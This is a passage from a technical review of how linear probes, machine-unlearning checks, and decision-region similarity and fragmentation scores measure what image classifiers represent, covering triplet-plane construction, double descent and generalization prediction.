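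Fröhlich and colleagues often found a strong one-way confusion at an early layer, where probes mistook flatfish for men but not the reverse. This happened because many of the flatfish photographs show an angler holding the fish. At the last layer, maples and oaks were often confused, apparently because the maples in the dataset tend to have red or yellow autumn leaves and the oaks green ones. When the researchers recoloured the leaves in five images of each tree, one misclassified maple was classified correctly, and the network's probability of "oak" fell for all five oaks. Ten images is a small test, but it supports the leaf-colour explanation, which could not be inferred from accuracy alone.

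Some of a probe's errors come from ambiguous images, and even a perfect layer geometry would not prevent them. When 31 people labelled the validation images of babies, boys, girls, men and women, they made fewer mistakes than the network but in a similar pattern.

### Information that the network does not use

A probe shows that a linear classifier can read the class from a layer, but the network itself may not read it that way. Research on machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data without retraining from scratch, gives a clear example.

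Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, made ResNet-18 networks "forget" one CIFAR-10 class. One method, random-label, trains the network further on that class with random labels. Another, SalUn, does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for the class. With both methods, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 94% to 0%. They then froze the networks and fitted new probes to the last representation, using the true labels of all ten classes. The probes correctly classified about 92% of the images in the forgotten class.

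Most of the forgetting happened in the final linear step, which normally has a weight vector for each class that points roughly towards the class's average representation. After unlearning, the vector for the forgotten class pointed elsewhere, while the representations of that class's images stayed close together. As a check, Gao and colleagues froze everything except the final step and applied the unlearning methods again. Accuracy on a single forgotten CIFAR-10 class still fell to nearly zero with almost every method, even though the representations had not changed.

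But 92% overstates how much the networks retained about the class. When a network was trained from scratch on only the other nine classes, a probe still recognized 77% of images from the tenth, because features that distinguish nine kinds of animals and vehicles are also useful for a tenth. Only the 15-point difference is therefore evidence of incomplete forgetting. Probe accuracy for three other methods was lower than for the retrained network, at 75%, 67% and 62%.

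Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, ran a similar experiment, also with ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Four methods reduced output accuracy on the forgotten class to almost zero, but probes still reached 70% to 83%. Probes on their retrained network reached only 45%, much less than Gao and colleagues' 77%. The two groups trained their networks differently, and Yong and colleagues fitted each probe for only ten epochs, which may not have been enough to find the best boundary.

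A fifth method, SCRUB, left the network with a probe accuracy of 46%, almost the same as after retraining, but with quite different geometry. On images of the forgotten class, separately retrained networks had an average CKA of 0.80 with each other, while the SCRUB network had an average of only 0.52 with them.

Yong and colleagues also trained the networks on five images of the forgotten class to see how soon they could recognize 90% of it again. Three unlearning methods, Amnesiac, SSD and POUR-D, had similar probe accuracies, between 70% and 75%. The SSD networks recovered after 25 to 35 epochs, POUR-D recovered after about 15 in two of three runs, and Amnesiac did not recover in any of three runs. The runs are few, but they suggest that probe accuracy is a poor guide to how easily a network relearns a class.

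Probe accuracy can overestimate or underestimate a layer's role in producing a network's answer. Testing whether the network uses some information requires changing that information and observing the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) does this for vision transformers that count objects, by replacing a vector inside the network with the corresponding vector from another image. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the vectors of the objects' patches, but replacing these vectors did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, replacing them changed the answer even though probes found little information about the count.

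### What the standard checks can rule out

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to separate what a layer represents from what a probe can learn by itself. The researcher gives the inputs random labels and fits the same kind of probe to them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the probe's selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

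If a probe does almost as well on random labels, its success on the real ones is weak evidence about the layer.

With images, this check can easily be trivial. If every image gets its own random label, no probe on any layer can do better than chance on held-out images. *To See or To Please* (2026) reports such a control for three models that process both images and text. Average accuracy on random two-way labels was 48% to 49%, compared with peaks of at least 99% on the real task. That result rules out errors such as test images leaking into the training set, but any layer would have produced it. A more demanding control would sort the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into ten random groups and train the probe to predict the group. A probe could succeed at this on new images, and if it did, equally good results on ten natural groups would not show that the layer arranges its classes into those groups.

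Random-network baselines test whether the architecture makes a target readable without any training. They matter most when the target is simple. In the cartoon scenes, the untrained ResNet-50 slightly beat the trained one on the forward test, and a probe on the raw pixels of shrunken images reached an R² of 0.995, better than any of the networks, so a high forward score there is not evidence of learning. The right baseline depends on the claim. For unlearning, it is a network retrained without the class, because an untrained network would be too easy to beat. *Excess Separability* (2026) sums up the general view that probe accuracy has meaning only relative to a stated control. It adds that a probe's failure is only weak evidence that information is absent, because the information may be present in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

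Testing a probe on held-out images rules out plain memorization. Testing it on a new kind of image is harder and shows whether the same boundary still works when irrelevant features change. Kutluozen and colleagues drew their scenes in two styles, underwater and Wild West, and tested probes fitted to one style on the other. The average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the base DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for an untrained copy, so training still helped. For CLIP, training made little difference on the new style (0.34 trained, 0.31 untrained), although the trained version had been far better within a single style.

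All three checks compare probe accuracy on images, so they cannot detect whether a layer has been stretched, whether the network uses the information the probe decodes, or whether a boundary has moved through a part of the space that contains no images.

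## How are decision-region similarity and fragmentation computed?

To compare classifiers at points between images, Somepalli and colleagues choose three images, lay a grid over a rectangular piece of the plane through them in input space, and record the class that a network predicts at each grid point. This gives a map of the network's decision regions. They compare two networks' maps to get the reproducibility score, and count the separate patches in one network's map to get the fragmentation score. Both scores need only predicted classes, so they can be computed for any classifier, including a linear probe.

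### Why the planes run through real images

Decision regions have almost no structure on a plane through three random points of input space, though such a plane would be easier to choose. Somepalli and colleagues drew planes through images of random pixels for six architectures, and each network assigned nearly every point to one or two classes. DenseNet, a convolutional network with many shortcut connections, labelled all of these images "bird", and their ViT labelled them "frog" or "automobile". Photographs with shuffled pixels gave similar results. On such planes, two networks would agree almost everywhere or almost nowhere, depending on whether they had the same default class.

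They also prove a lemma that offers an explanation. Let f be one output of a network, such as the probability of "frog", and let each of an image's n pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The lemma assumes that f changes smoothly, so that for some constant L

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ (L/√n)·‖x − y‖

for any two images x and y, where ‖x − y‖ is the straight-line distance between them. An all-black image and an all-white one are √n apart, so L limits how much f can change over that distance. Now let x be an image in which every pixel value is random, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. Then f(x) lies within t of its median value with probability at least

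1 − L·exp(−πnt²/L²) / (πt√n).

(The published statement has 2π in the exponent, but the last line of the proof has π, which is what the underlying inequality gives.)

The proof relies on the fact that most of a high-dimensional cube lies close to any set that fills half of it. In the cube of possible CIFAR-10 images, where opposite corners are 55 apart, all but 0.7% of the cube lies within a distance of 1 from any such set. The images where f is at or below its median form such a set. Since f can rise by at most L/55 over a distance of 1, it exceeds its median by more than L/55 on at most 0.7% of the cube. The same argument, starting from the images where f is at or above its median, gives the same bound for values below the median.

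The strength of this guarantee depends on L. For CIFAR-10 and t = 0.1, the probability is at least 99.4% if L is 5 and at least 10% if L is 20, but the lemma guarantees nothing once L reaches about 22. L is probably higher than that in real networks. If moving an image by a distance of 1 lowers the probability of its class from 0.9 to 0.4, then L is at least 27. A distance of 1 can mean changing each pixel value by only about 5 of its 256 brightness levels. Paiton and colleagues found that for an ordinarily trained network, changes too small to notice moved test images across a boundary in about 50 mutually perpendicular directions. L must bound the slope of f everywhere, including these steep places near photographs, even if f is much flatter among random pixels. The lemma shows why we should expect near-constant outputs from a smooth network, but the drawings are better evidence that real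 networks have them.

Planes through photographs avoid the problem because training shapes the boundaries there, even though most points on these planes are not photographs either. The point halfway between a photograph of a frog and one of a truck, for example, looks like a double exposure. Somepalli and colleagues took this idea from mixup, a training method that blends pairs of images.

Comparing two networks' predictions on ordinary images takes less computation than comparing them on planes. Somepalli and colleagues tried this with networks trained from different random starting weights. Two ResNet-18 networks agreed on 96.0% of the test images, on 84.0% of images that had been cropped, rotated, blurred or otherwise altered, and on 83.7% of the points on triplet planes. All three measures ranked four architectures in the same order. Planes are therefore unnecessary if the only aim is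 to rank architectures by how consistently they classify. However, planes also show where between the images two networks disagree and allow fragments to be counted, which separate images do not.

### Building a triplet plane

The plane through images x₁, x₂ and x₃ needs two perpendicular directions of length 1. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2024), in *Is network fragmentation a useful complexity measure?*, set out the construction in full. In slightly simplified notation, it starts with the differences v₁ = x₂ − x₁ and v₂ = x₃ − x₁. The two directions are

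u = v₁ / ‖v₁‖ and w = (v₂ − (u·v₂)u) / ‖v₂ − (u·v₂)u‖.

The direction u points from the first image to the second. Subtracting (u·v₂)u removes the part of v₂ that runs along u, so w is perpendicular to u. Each grid point is then

s = x₁ + [(1 − α)·min(0, u·v₂) + α·max(‖v₁‖, u·v₂)]u + β(w·v₂)w.

As α and β run from 0 to 1, s covers the smallest rectangle that contains all three images and has one side parallel to the line from x₁ to x₂. Suppose x₂ is 10 units from x₁, and x₃ is 4 units along the same direction and 8 units off to the side. The rectangle measures 10 by 8. If x₃ were 4 units in the opposite direction instead, the minimum in the formula would be −4, and the rectangle would run from −4 to 10 along that line.

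The formula in Somepalli and colleagues' paper does not divide v₁ by its length. Taken literally, it multiplies v₁ by at least its squared length, so for images 10 units apart, α = 1 gives a point at least 1,000 units away. The normalised version avoids this.

Padding extends the rectangle slightly so that the images do not sit at its edge. Mouton and colleagues let α and β run from −ρ to 1 + ρ, and Somepalli and colleagues use −0.1 to 1.1, or ρ = 0.1. With ρ = 0.1, the rectangle in the example grows from 10 by 8 to 12 by 9.6. With 50 points on each side, neighbouring points are about 0.24 units apart along the longer side and 0.20 along the shorter.

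At most 35% of the padded rectangle lies between the three images, although Somepalli and colleagues justify the method partly by its focus on that region. The triangle formed by the images fills at most half of the unpadded rectangle, and padding the rectangle by 10% on every side multiplies its area by 1.44. Points inside the triangle are blends of the three images. The others are extrapolations, and some have pixel values below 0 or above 1, which no real image can have.

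The order of the images also matters a little. Swapping x₂ and x₃ leaves the plane unchanged but rotates the rectangle, so the grid covers different extrapolated points.

### From maps to scores

Let f(s, θ) be the class that a network with weights θ predicts at point s, and let Sⱼ be the set of grid points on plane j. With N planes, the reproducibility score of two networks is

R(θ₁, θ₂) = (1/N) Σⱼ |{s in Sⱼ : f(s, θ₁) = f(s, θ₂)}| / |Sⱼ|,

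where the vertical bars count points. The score is the share of grid points at which the two networks predict the same class, averaged over the planes. It runs from 0 to 1. Decision-region similarity (DRS) is the same calculation with linear probes in place of whole networks. Sharon and Dar pool the points from all planes before dividing, which gives the same result because every plane has equally many points.

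Somepalli and colleagues describe their score as corresponding to "intersection over union", and the script that computes it in their published code is called calculate_iou.py. This is misleading. Their formula treats each map as a set of pairs, each consisting of a point and its predicted class, and divides the number of pairs the two maps share by the number of grid points. A true intersection over union would divide by the number of different pairs in the two maps together. If the maps agree on a share a of the points, the union contains 2 − a pairs per grid point, so

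intersection over union = a / (2 − a).

An agreement of 0.80 corresponds to an intersection over union of 0.67. The two measures always rank comparisons in the same order, but a reader used to intersection over union from other image tasks would overestimate how similar the networks are if they read agreement the same way.

The fragmentation score uses one classifier at a time. Two points belong to the same fragment if a path within the triplet plane can connect them without leaving their class. If nⱼ(θ) is the number of fragments on plane j, the score is

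F(θ) = (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ(θ).

Somepalli and colleagues count fragments with a watershed method, an image-processing technique that grows patches outwards from starting points until they meet. It requires no optimization or gradients, unlike an earlier method by Fawzi and colleagues that searches for a path between two given images.

### A worked example

The maps below show how two classifiers label the same 5 by 5 grid. Each number is a class. The triplet's three images are at the top left, top right and bottom left.

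| Row | Map A | Map B | Points that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 1 1 2 2 | 1 1 1 2 2 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 2 2 | 1 2 1 2 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 1 3 2 2 | 1 1 3 2 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 3 3 3 2 | 3 3 3 1 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 3 3 3 3 3 | 3 1 3 3 3 | 4 |

Both classifiers label the three images 1, 2 and 3, so comparing their predictions on the images alone would show no difference. Across the grid, they agree at 22 of 25 points, an agreement of 0.88. The intersection over union is 22/28, or 0.79.

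Map A has three fragments, one for each class. In map B, the second point of row 2 is an isolated piece of class 2, and the fourth point of row 4 and the second point of row 5 are isolated pieces of class 1. Each class's large patch is still in one piece, so map B has six fragments. Changing three points lowered the agreement by only 0.12 but doubled the number of fragments.

The agreement can also change while the number of fragments stays the same. If we swap labels 1 and 2 throughout map A, the new map still has three fragments but agrees with the old one only on the ten points of class 3, an agreement of 0.40.

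### Which triplets, and how many?

The usual grid has 50 points on each side, or 2,500 per plane. The main studies differ in how many planes they use and how they choose the images.

| Study | Score | Planes | Images in each triplet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somepalli and colleagues | Reproducibility | 500 | Random training images |
| Somepalli and colleagues | Fragmentation | 1,000 | Random training images, or three from one class |
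| Sharon and Dar | DRS and fragmentation | 500 | Random training images |
| Mouton and colleagues | Fragmentation | 500 | Three training images from one class |

The minimum fragmentation score depends on how the triplets are chosen. If a classifier labels all three images correctly, its map has at least as many fragments as there are different classes among the images. For triplets from a single class, the minimum is one. Three random images from ten equally common classes come from 2.71 different classes on average, so a classifier that labels them all correctly scores at least 2.71. Scores from the two kinds of triplet are not comparable, because a score of 4 would mean three fragments per plane above the minimum with same-class triplets but at most 1.3 with random ones.

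Sharon and Dar's planes all lie in input space, while Mouton and colleagues can also build planes from the three images' representations at a layer.

The 1.25 million points (500 planes of 2,500 points each) are not independent observations, because points on the same plane lie near the same three images and agreement tends to be correlated across them. If agreement varies from plane to plane with a standard deviation of 0.15, the standard error of the average over 500 planes is 0.15/√500, or about 0.007. More planes would reduce this error, but a finer grid would hardly help.

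Using the same planes for every comparison cancels some of the error, because an unusual plane affects all the results in a similar way. Sharon and Dar use one fixed set of 500 triplets for all their DRS experiments, and Mouton and colleagues use the same triplets for every network. Differences between networks or between points in training are therefore more reliable than the absolute scores, but using a single set doesn't show how the results would change with different triplets.

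Related work suggests that sampling choices can greatly affect measurements of decision regions. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, connected four images of the same predicted class in a loop and tried to fill the loop with a surface that stayed inside the class. For two networks, reordering the same four images changed whether the simplest surface worked in about one class in five. They conclude that an average "describes a sampling protocol as much as it describes a region". A triplet score also averages over cross-sections the researcher chose, so it needs the same caution.

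### How fine does the grid have to be?

A grid can miss any patch that fits between its points. On a square grid, a round patch always contains at least one point if its radius is more than 0.71 times the spacing. If its radius is a quarter of the spacing, it has only about a 20% chance of containing a point.

Swaminathan and Akgün tested their method on an artificial region with a hole of known size. With the resolution set to 0.5, in units of roughly one brightness level per pixel value, the method detected holes with a radius of 0.5 or more and missed those with a radius of 0.25 or less. The exact limit applies only to that region and method, but any method that checks a finite number of points has some such limit. They also rechecked two finished surfaces at 8,450 points, and six had the wrong class. All six were inside patches so small that the method had not checked their interiors.

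A coarse grid can also make the fragment count too high. If a corridor narrower than the grid spacing connects two large patches, the grid may have no points inside the corridor, and the patches will then count as separate fragments. Fragments may also connect just outside the rectangle, so the amount of padding affects the count.

Grid resolution affects agreement much less than it affects the fragment count. Agreement estimates an area, which changes only slightly if the grid misses a tiny patch. The fragment count can keep rising as the grid gets finer, until the grid resolves the smallest patches. Fragmentation scores from grids of different resolution are therefore not directly comparable, even if the triplets are the same.

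The code from Somepalli and colleagues computes scores on a grid with 50 points per side but makes drawings with 500 per side. A drawing therefore has 100 times as many points and can show fragments that the score does not include.

Sharon and Dar used a coarser grid to reduce computation. For their DRS comparisons, they sampled about 1,120 moments in the training of ResNet-18. With 1.25 million grid points at each moment, the network had to process 1.4 billion images, seven times as many as in its 4,000 epochs of training. A grid with 500 points per side would have required 140 billion. Even with the coarse grid, the DRS experiments took so much computation that they ran them on only some of their networks.

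A finer grid cannot show boundaries outside the triplet plane, which contains only two independent directions, both leading towards other images. Paiton and colleagues deliberately searched for directions in which a boundary lies very close to an image and found roughly 50, but a triplet plane will rarely contain any of them. An image can therefore sit in the middle of a large patch of its own class on the map even though an invisible change in another direction would alter its label. Paiton and colleagues also found that boundaries curved much more within the subspaces spanned by these directions than within random subspaces, so the choice of cross-section affects how the boundaries look.

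### Which grid points are connected?

Fragments are defined using paths in a continuous plane, so counting them on a grid requires a rule for which neighbouring points are connected. The stricter rule connects a point only to those directly above, below, left and right of it. The looser rule also connects it to its four diagonal neighbours. The maps in the example have three and six fragments under both rules, but the two rules can give very different counts when regions are narrow.

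Suppose a narrow strip of class 2 runs diagonally across a 5 by 5 map, so that the five points on the diagonal belong to class 2 and the other 20 to class 1. The strip divides class 1 into two parts, so the plane has three fragments. Under the strict rule, the five diagonal points count as separate fragments, for a total of seven. Under the loose rule, the diagonal points form one fragment, but the two parts of class 1 also connect diagonally across the strip, for a total of two, even though two regions cannot cross each other like this in a real plane.

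On a finer grid, the strip would be several points wide, and both rules would give the right answer. Counting with both rules is therefore a quick way to check whether the grid is fine enough. If the two counts differ greatly, many regions are only about one grid point wide.

A watershed method requires further decisions, such as where the patches start to grow and when to merge them. Replacing it with a simple search for connected points may give different scores for the same predictions.

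### Large and small regions

The reproducibility score weights every grid point equally, so a class that covers most of the plane largely determines the result. Two networks could disagree completely about a class that covers 2% of the area and still have an agreement of 0.98. The fragmentation score instead counts each fragment once, whether it covers half of the map or a single grid point.

Mouton and colleagues define two scores that account for fragment size. Foreign-region coverage is the share of the plane's area in fragments that contain none of the three images. Foreign-class coverage is the share of the area in fragments whose class matches none of the three images. In the example, foreign-region coverage is 0 for map A and 0.12 (3/25) for map B. Foreign-class coverage is 0 for both because every patch belongs to class 1, 2 or 3. Foreign-class coverage is more informative when all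 three images share a class, because every other class then counts as foreign. On average, both scores were better than the plain fragment count at predicting how well networks generalize to new images.

The planes also differ in size. Three images define a larger rectangle when they are less similar. Every rectangle has 2,500 grid points, so the points are further apart on larger ones, and the smallest patch that the grid can reliably detect is also larger. The average gives every plane equal weight.

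### How much agreement would chance give?

An agreement of 0.80 sounds high, but its meaning depends on how large the regions are. Suppose the first map gives a share a_c of the points to class c, and the second gives it a share b_c. If the positions of the classes in the two maps were unrelated, the expected agreement would be

Σ_c a_c·b_c.

Map A assigns 8, 7 and 10 points to classes 1, 2 and 3, and map B assigns 9, 8 and 8. Chance agreement is therefore (8·9 + 7·8 + 10·8)/625, or 0.33. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction for chance agreement, divides the observed agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. Here it is (0.88 − 0.33)/(1 − 0.33), or 0.82.

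The correction makes much more difference when one class dominates. If both maps give 90% of their points to "frog" and divide the rest equally among nine other classes, chance agreement is 0.81. An observed agreement of 0.85 would be only about a fifth of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Same-class triplets are likely to produce maps like this, because one class can cover most of the plane.

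A chance level of 0.10, based on ten equally common classes, is too low for triplet planes. A plane through a frog, a truck and a ship will usually consist largely of those three classes, and networks that fit the training data perfectly must agree at the three images themselves. A more demanding baseline would label each grid point with the class of the nearest of the three images and measure how well each network agrees with those labels. If two networks agreed with each other no more than with this baseline, their agreement might only mean that both had learned the labels of the three images.

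Untrained networks are an extreme case. Swaminathan and Akgün found that one put all 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images in the same class. Two such networks would have a reproducibility score close to 1 if they favoured the same class and close to 0 if they did not, but neither score would provide information about where the boundaries lie. Each network's fragmentation score would be close to 1, the lowest possible value, so a low score does not necessarily indicate a good classifier. To get several regions to compare, Swaminathan and Akgün subtracted each class's average score before choosing the class with the highest score. Sharon and Dar train a probe on each layer even before the network itself is trained, so their earliest maps do not depend on the arbitrary default class of an untrained output layer.

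## What do the scores show about whole networks?

Somepalli and colleagues applied the region scores to whole networks and found that agreement between two networks depends on more than their accuracy, and that fragmentation and test error peak at about the same model size. Later researchers tested whether fragmentation predicts how well a network generalizes, and used agreement to see where unlearning changes a network.

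### Agreement between training runs

Somepalli and colleagues trained each architecture five times on CIFAR-10 and compared the runs on triplet planes to measure how much the starting weights matter. They used several convolutional designs, including VGG-19, DenseNet and WideResNet (a ResNet with many more filters per layer). They also used a ViT, a fully connected network and MLP-Mixer, which cuts images into patches like a ViT but mixes them with small fully connected networks instead of self-attention.

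The convolutional networks all had similar decision regions, while the other three designs differed from them and from each other. On one plane, for example, the ViT and MLP-Mixer consistently had an "automobile" region that the convolutional networks lacked. Shortcut connections made little difference, since VGG-19 has none and its regions still resembled those of ResNet-18 and DenseNet. Wider convolutional networks tended to have more similar regions from run to run, and the widest WideResNet had the highest reproducibility score.

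Some of these differences come from accuracy. Two networks that each classify 95% of test images correctly must agree on at least 90% of them, while two networks at 75% could agree on as few as 50%. These minimums don't apply to the points between images, but less accurate networks have more room to disagree there too. Somepalli and colleagues attribute the differences to inductive bias, the tendency of an architecture to learn some boundaries rather than others when many fit the training data. The scores alone cannot separate the effect of inductive bias from that of accuracy.

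Distillation, in which a "student" network learns to reproduce the outputs of a trained "teacher", provides a better-controlled comparison. Somepalli and colleagues compared each student with a network that had the same architecture and starting weights but was trained in the ordinary way. In almost every pairing, the student agreed more with the teacher than the ordinarily trained network did. The teacher's outputs therefore carry some information about where its decision boundaries lie, and the reproducibility score can detect that the student has learned it.

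The score also showed a change that is hard to see in the maps. Somepalli and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with and without mixup, which blends pairs of training images, and judged the maps to be almost the same. But the two versions agreed on only 77.4% of grid points, compared with about 84% for two ordinary runs.

### The choice of optimizer

Somepalli and colleagues also compared Adam, SGD, and SGD with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM). SAM is designed to find weights whose neighbours also give a low loss. At each step it moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The researchers chose the learning rate separately for each architecture and optimizer, and averaged test accuracy over three runs.

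| Network | Agreement, Adam | Agreement, SGD | Agreement, SGD + SAM | Accuracy, Adam | Accuracy, SGD | Accuracy, SGD + SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.81% | 83.74% | 87.22% | 93.04% | 95.30% | 95.68% |
| VGG-19 | 81.19% | 80.92% | 84.21% | 92.87% | 93.13% | 93.90% |
| MLP-Mixer | 67.80% | 66.51% | 68.06% | 82.22% | 82.04% | 82.18% |
| ViT | 69.55% | 75.13% | 75.19% | 70.89% | 75.49% | 74.72% |

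For ResNet-18, agreement and accuracy rise together, but at different rates. Adding SAM to SGD cut the share of points where two runs disagreed by about a fifth, from 16.3% to 12.8%, while test error fell by about a twelfth, from 4.70% to 4.32%. For the ViT, SAM barely changed agreement and slightly reduced accuracy.

Somepalli and colleagues conclude that SGD gives more reproducible boundaries than Adam. Their figures support this for ResNet-18 and the ViT, but VGG-19 and MLP-Mixer were slightly more reproducible with Adam. SAM's advantage is more consistent, although for MLP-Mixer and the ViT it is too small to be meaningful.

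The mismatch between agreement and accuracy is clearest across architectures. With SGD, MLP-Mixer was 6.6 percentage points more accurate than the ViT, but two runs of MLP-Mixer agreed on 8.6 percentage points less of the plane than two runs of the ViT. Accuracy therefore does not fully explain agreement. High agreement is also not good in itself, because two networks can make the same mistakes.

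### Fragmentation near the interpolation threshold

Somepalli and colleagues' best-known result concerns double descent. They trained ResNet-18 networks of many widths, from k = 1 to the standard k = 64, for 4,000 epochs with Adam at a low learning rate. They trained one series on clean labels and another with 20% label noise, using the same wrong labels for every network.

The first maps show the decision regions around three correctly labelled images. With label noise, the network of width 4 classified only one of them correctly. The network of width 10 classified all three correctly, but its regions had broken up into many irregular patches. At width 20, there were fewer patches and the boundaries were smoother.

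The fragmentation score confirmed this pattern over 1,000 planes. With label noise, it peaked sharply near k = 10, where test error also peaked. The reproducibility score dipped there, so most of the extra fragments were in different places from one run to the next. Very narrow and very wide networks had fewer fragments, and their decision regions varied less between runs. Narrow networks are consistent because they can form only simple boundaries, and wide ones because training does not produce the complicated boundaries they could form.

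Agreement also dipped when Somepalli and colleagues kept the starting weights fixed and varied the data sampling. This matters because classical theory attributes the error peak to variance, which is how much the fitted model changes from one sample of training data to another. According to their appendix, however, they changed the order of the data, which is a milder test than drawing a new training set.

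With clean labels, test error showed no double descent, but fragmentation had a smaller peak near k = 7 and agreement also dipped. A network can therefore become more fragmented without becoming noticeably less accurate. In this case, the extra fragments presumably lay where few test images fall.

Both peaks occur at smaller widths than perfect fitting requires. With clean labels, the peak was at k = 7, but training error reached zero at about k = 10. With noisy labels, networks of width 10 had fitted most of the correctly labelled images but not all of the mislabelled ones, and training error reached zero only at a much larger width. Somepalli and colleagues point out that in simple models, by contrast, test error peaks exactly when training error reaches zero. *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* suggests that such mismatches arise because width is too coarse a control to locate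 the threshold exactly.

Mouton and colleagues reproduced the main result with a different network and less label noise. They trained small convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 for 500 epochs, using three sets of starting weights for each width. In one of two series, they gave 10% of the images wrong labels. Fragmentation closely followed test error as width increased, including during the second descent, and was higher in the series with wrong labels.

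They also measured fragmentation during training, for widths of 4, 10 and 64. After the first epoch, fragmentation followed the error on validation images. When the networks trained on noisy labels began to do worse on those images than the networks trained on clean labels, the fragmentation of the two groups diverged too, even though every triplet came from the training set. The first epoch is an exception because an untrained network has very few fragments and very high error.

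Large weights might contribute to fragmentation by making a network's outputs change more abruptly, but they do not explain it. Mouton and colleagues measured the overall size of each layer's weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and the average absolute weight. The overall size changed smoothly with width, with nothing unusual near the peak. The average absolute weight did rise near the peak in the first two convolutional layers, but it rose for clean and noisy labels alike, although fragmentation was much lower with clean labels.

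### Do the wrong labels themselves cause the error peak?

Somepalli and colleagues argue that the error peak comes mostly from extra fragments that the network does not need in order to fit its training images. The peak could instead come directly from the patches of the wrong class around mislabelled images, if nearby test images fall inside them.

The first piece of evidence is the fragment count. Wide networks have fewer fragments than networks of width k = 10, even though they fit more of the mislabelled images (almost all of them). Most of the fragments at k = 10 are therefore not needed to fit the labels.

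The other evidence comes from margins, where an image's margin is the distance one can move from it in a random direction before the predicted class changes, averaged over ten directions. Across 5,000 images, the median margin grew with width from k = 10 upwards. It also grew among the mislabelled images alone. So the wrong patches became larger while test error fell, which is the opposite of what one would expect if those patches caused the peak.

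In plots of planes through one mislabelled and two correctly labelled automobile images, the mislabelled image lay very close to a decision boundary at k = 10. At k = 64, it lay in the middle of a smooth region of the class it was wrongly labelled as.

The main weakness of the margin argument is that it uses random directions. A step in a random direction adds something like static to the image, and test images do not differ from training images in that way. A patch could grow in those directions while shrinking in directions that lead to other photographs. *Neural Expansion* (2026) reports similar behavior in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits. Between the first and the 50th epoch, the average distance to the boundary grew by about two thirds, but it fell in the directions to which the network was most sensitive.

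*Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation* fills part of this gap. It measures predictions along paths of images altered slightly by removing some of the finest detail from each colour channel, so every point still looks like a photograph. Near the threshold, convolutional networks trained with 20% label noise fitted mislabelled images only in a very small neighbourhood, while wide networks confidently predicted the wrong label over a much larger one. The regions given the wrong label therefore also grow in more realistic directions, although these altered images are still much closer to the original than a typical test image.

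Another of its experiments shows that the patches do matter when most of a class is mislabelled. The researchers gave wrong labels to 80% of the training images in 20 of the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and left the other classes unchanged. Test error still showed double descent on the unchanged classes but not on the corrupted ones, even though the wide networks were again smooth around their training images. When noise is spread evenly, a mislabelled image has many correctly labelled images of its true class around it, and they limit its effect. The corrupted classes have few correctly labelled images, so a smoother network mainly spreads the wrong labels.

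The margin argument also explains only why error falls between k = 10 and k = 64. The wrong patches could still account for some of the error that remains in the widest networks.

In *Unraveling the Enigma of Double Descent*, Gu, Zheng and Aste (2023) proposed a rival explanation based on the last representation before the output. They suggested that wide networks isolate mislabelled images by placing them among correctly labelled images of their true class. A new image that resembles a mislabelled frog would then have mostly frogs around it. To test this, they found the nearest correctly labelled neighbours of each mislabelled image and checked whether most belonged to its true class.

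In fully connected networks trained on 4,000 handwritten digits, about 70% of mislabelled images passed this check before the threshold and nearly 100% passed after it. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the share fell near the error peak and then recovered to about 60%. In ResNet-18, the share fell to zero at the threshold and stayed there because the neighbours of mislabelled images now belonged to the wrong class, yet test error still fell a second time.

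Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts their hypothesis. Somepalli and colleagues found the fragmentation peak in the same network, ResNet-18, so isolation in the last representation cannot explain the second descent there. Unnecessary fragments remain the better explanation for the peak when wrong labels are spread evenly, but the evidence is still correlational. A direct test would be to remove the extra fragments without changing anything else and see whether the error disappears.

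### Can fragmentation predict generalization?

Tracking test error across a series of widths is a fairly easy test for a score, because only the width varies. Mouton and colleagues therefore turned to PGDL (Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning), a benchmark from a 2020 competition. It consists of trained convolutional image classifiers in eight tasks, numbered 1 to 9 with no Task 3. The networks in each task share an architecture family and a dataset but differ in their hyperparameters, the settings for design and training. The aim is to rank the networks by generalization gap, the difference between training and test accuracy, using only the networks and their training images.

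The benchmark's own metric is conditional mutual information, which measures how much a score helps predict which of two networks has the larger gap when some of their hyperparameters are already known. A value of 0 means the score adds no information, and 100 would mean it always identifies the network with the larger gap. The metric takes the lowest value over different sets of known hyperparameters, so a score that only reflects a hyperparameter such as depth gets a low value.

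Mouton and colleagues tested the fragmentation score and their two coverage scores, which measure the area of foreign patches instead of counting them. They compared these scores with the three strongest earlier measures they knew. One of these measures, the constrained margin, is the distance from training images to the decision boundary along the directions in which the images vary most.

| Measure | Task 1 | Task 5 | Mean, Tasks 1–5 | Mean, Tasks 6–9 |
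|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation score | 3.25 | 31.23 | 15.87 | 17.01 |
| Foreign-region coverage | 0.08 | 23.41 | 19.74 | 25.90 |
| Foreign-class coverage | 0.08 | 22.61 | 19.96 | 25.94 |
| Constrained margin | 39.49 | 4.93 | 29.46 | 27.26 |
| Response to altered images | 0.04 | 20.33 | 23.05 | 24.18 |
| Quality of representations | 0.00 | 15.92 | 19.94 | 22.92 |

The last column matters most because the benchmark reserves Tasks 6 to 9 for final testing. Foreign-class coverage came second there, close behind the constrained margin. Mouton and colleagues call all three of their scores competitive, but this overstates how well plain fragmentation did, since it had the lowest mean in both groups of tasks.

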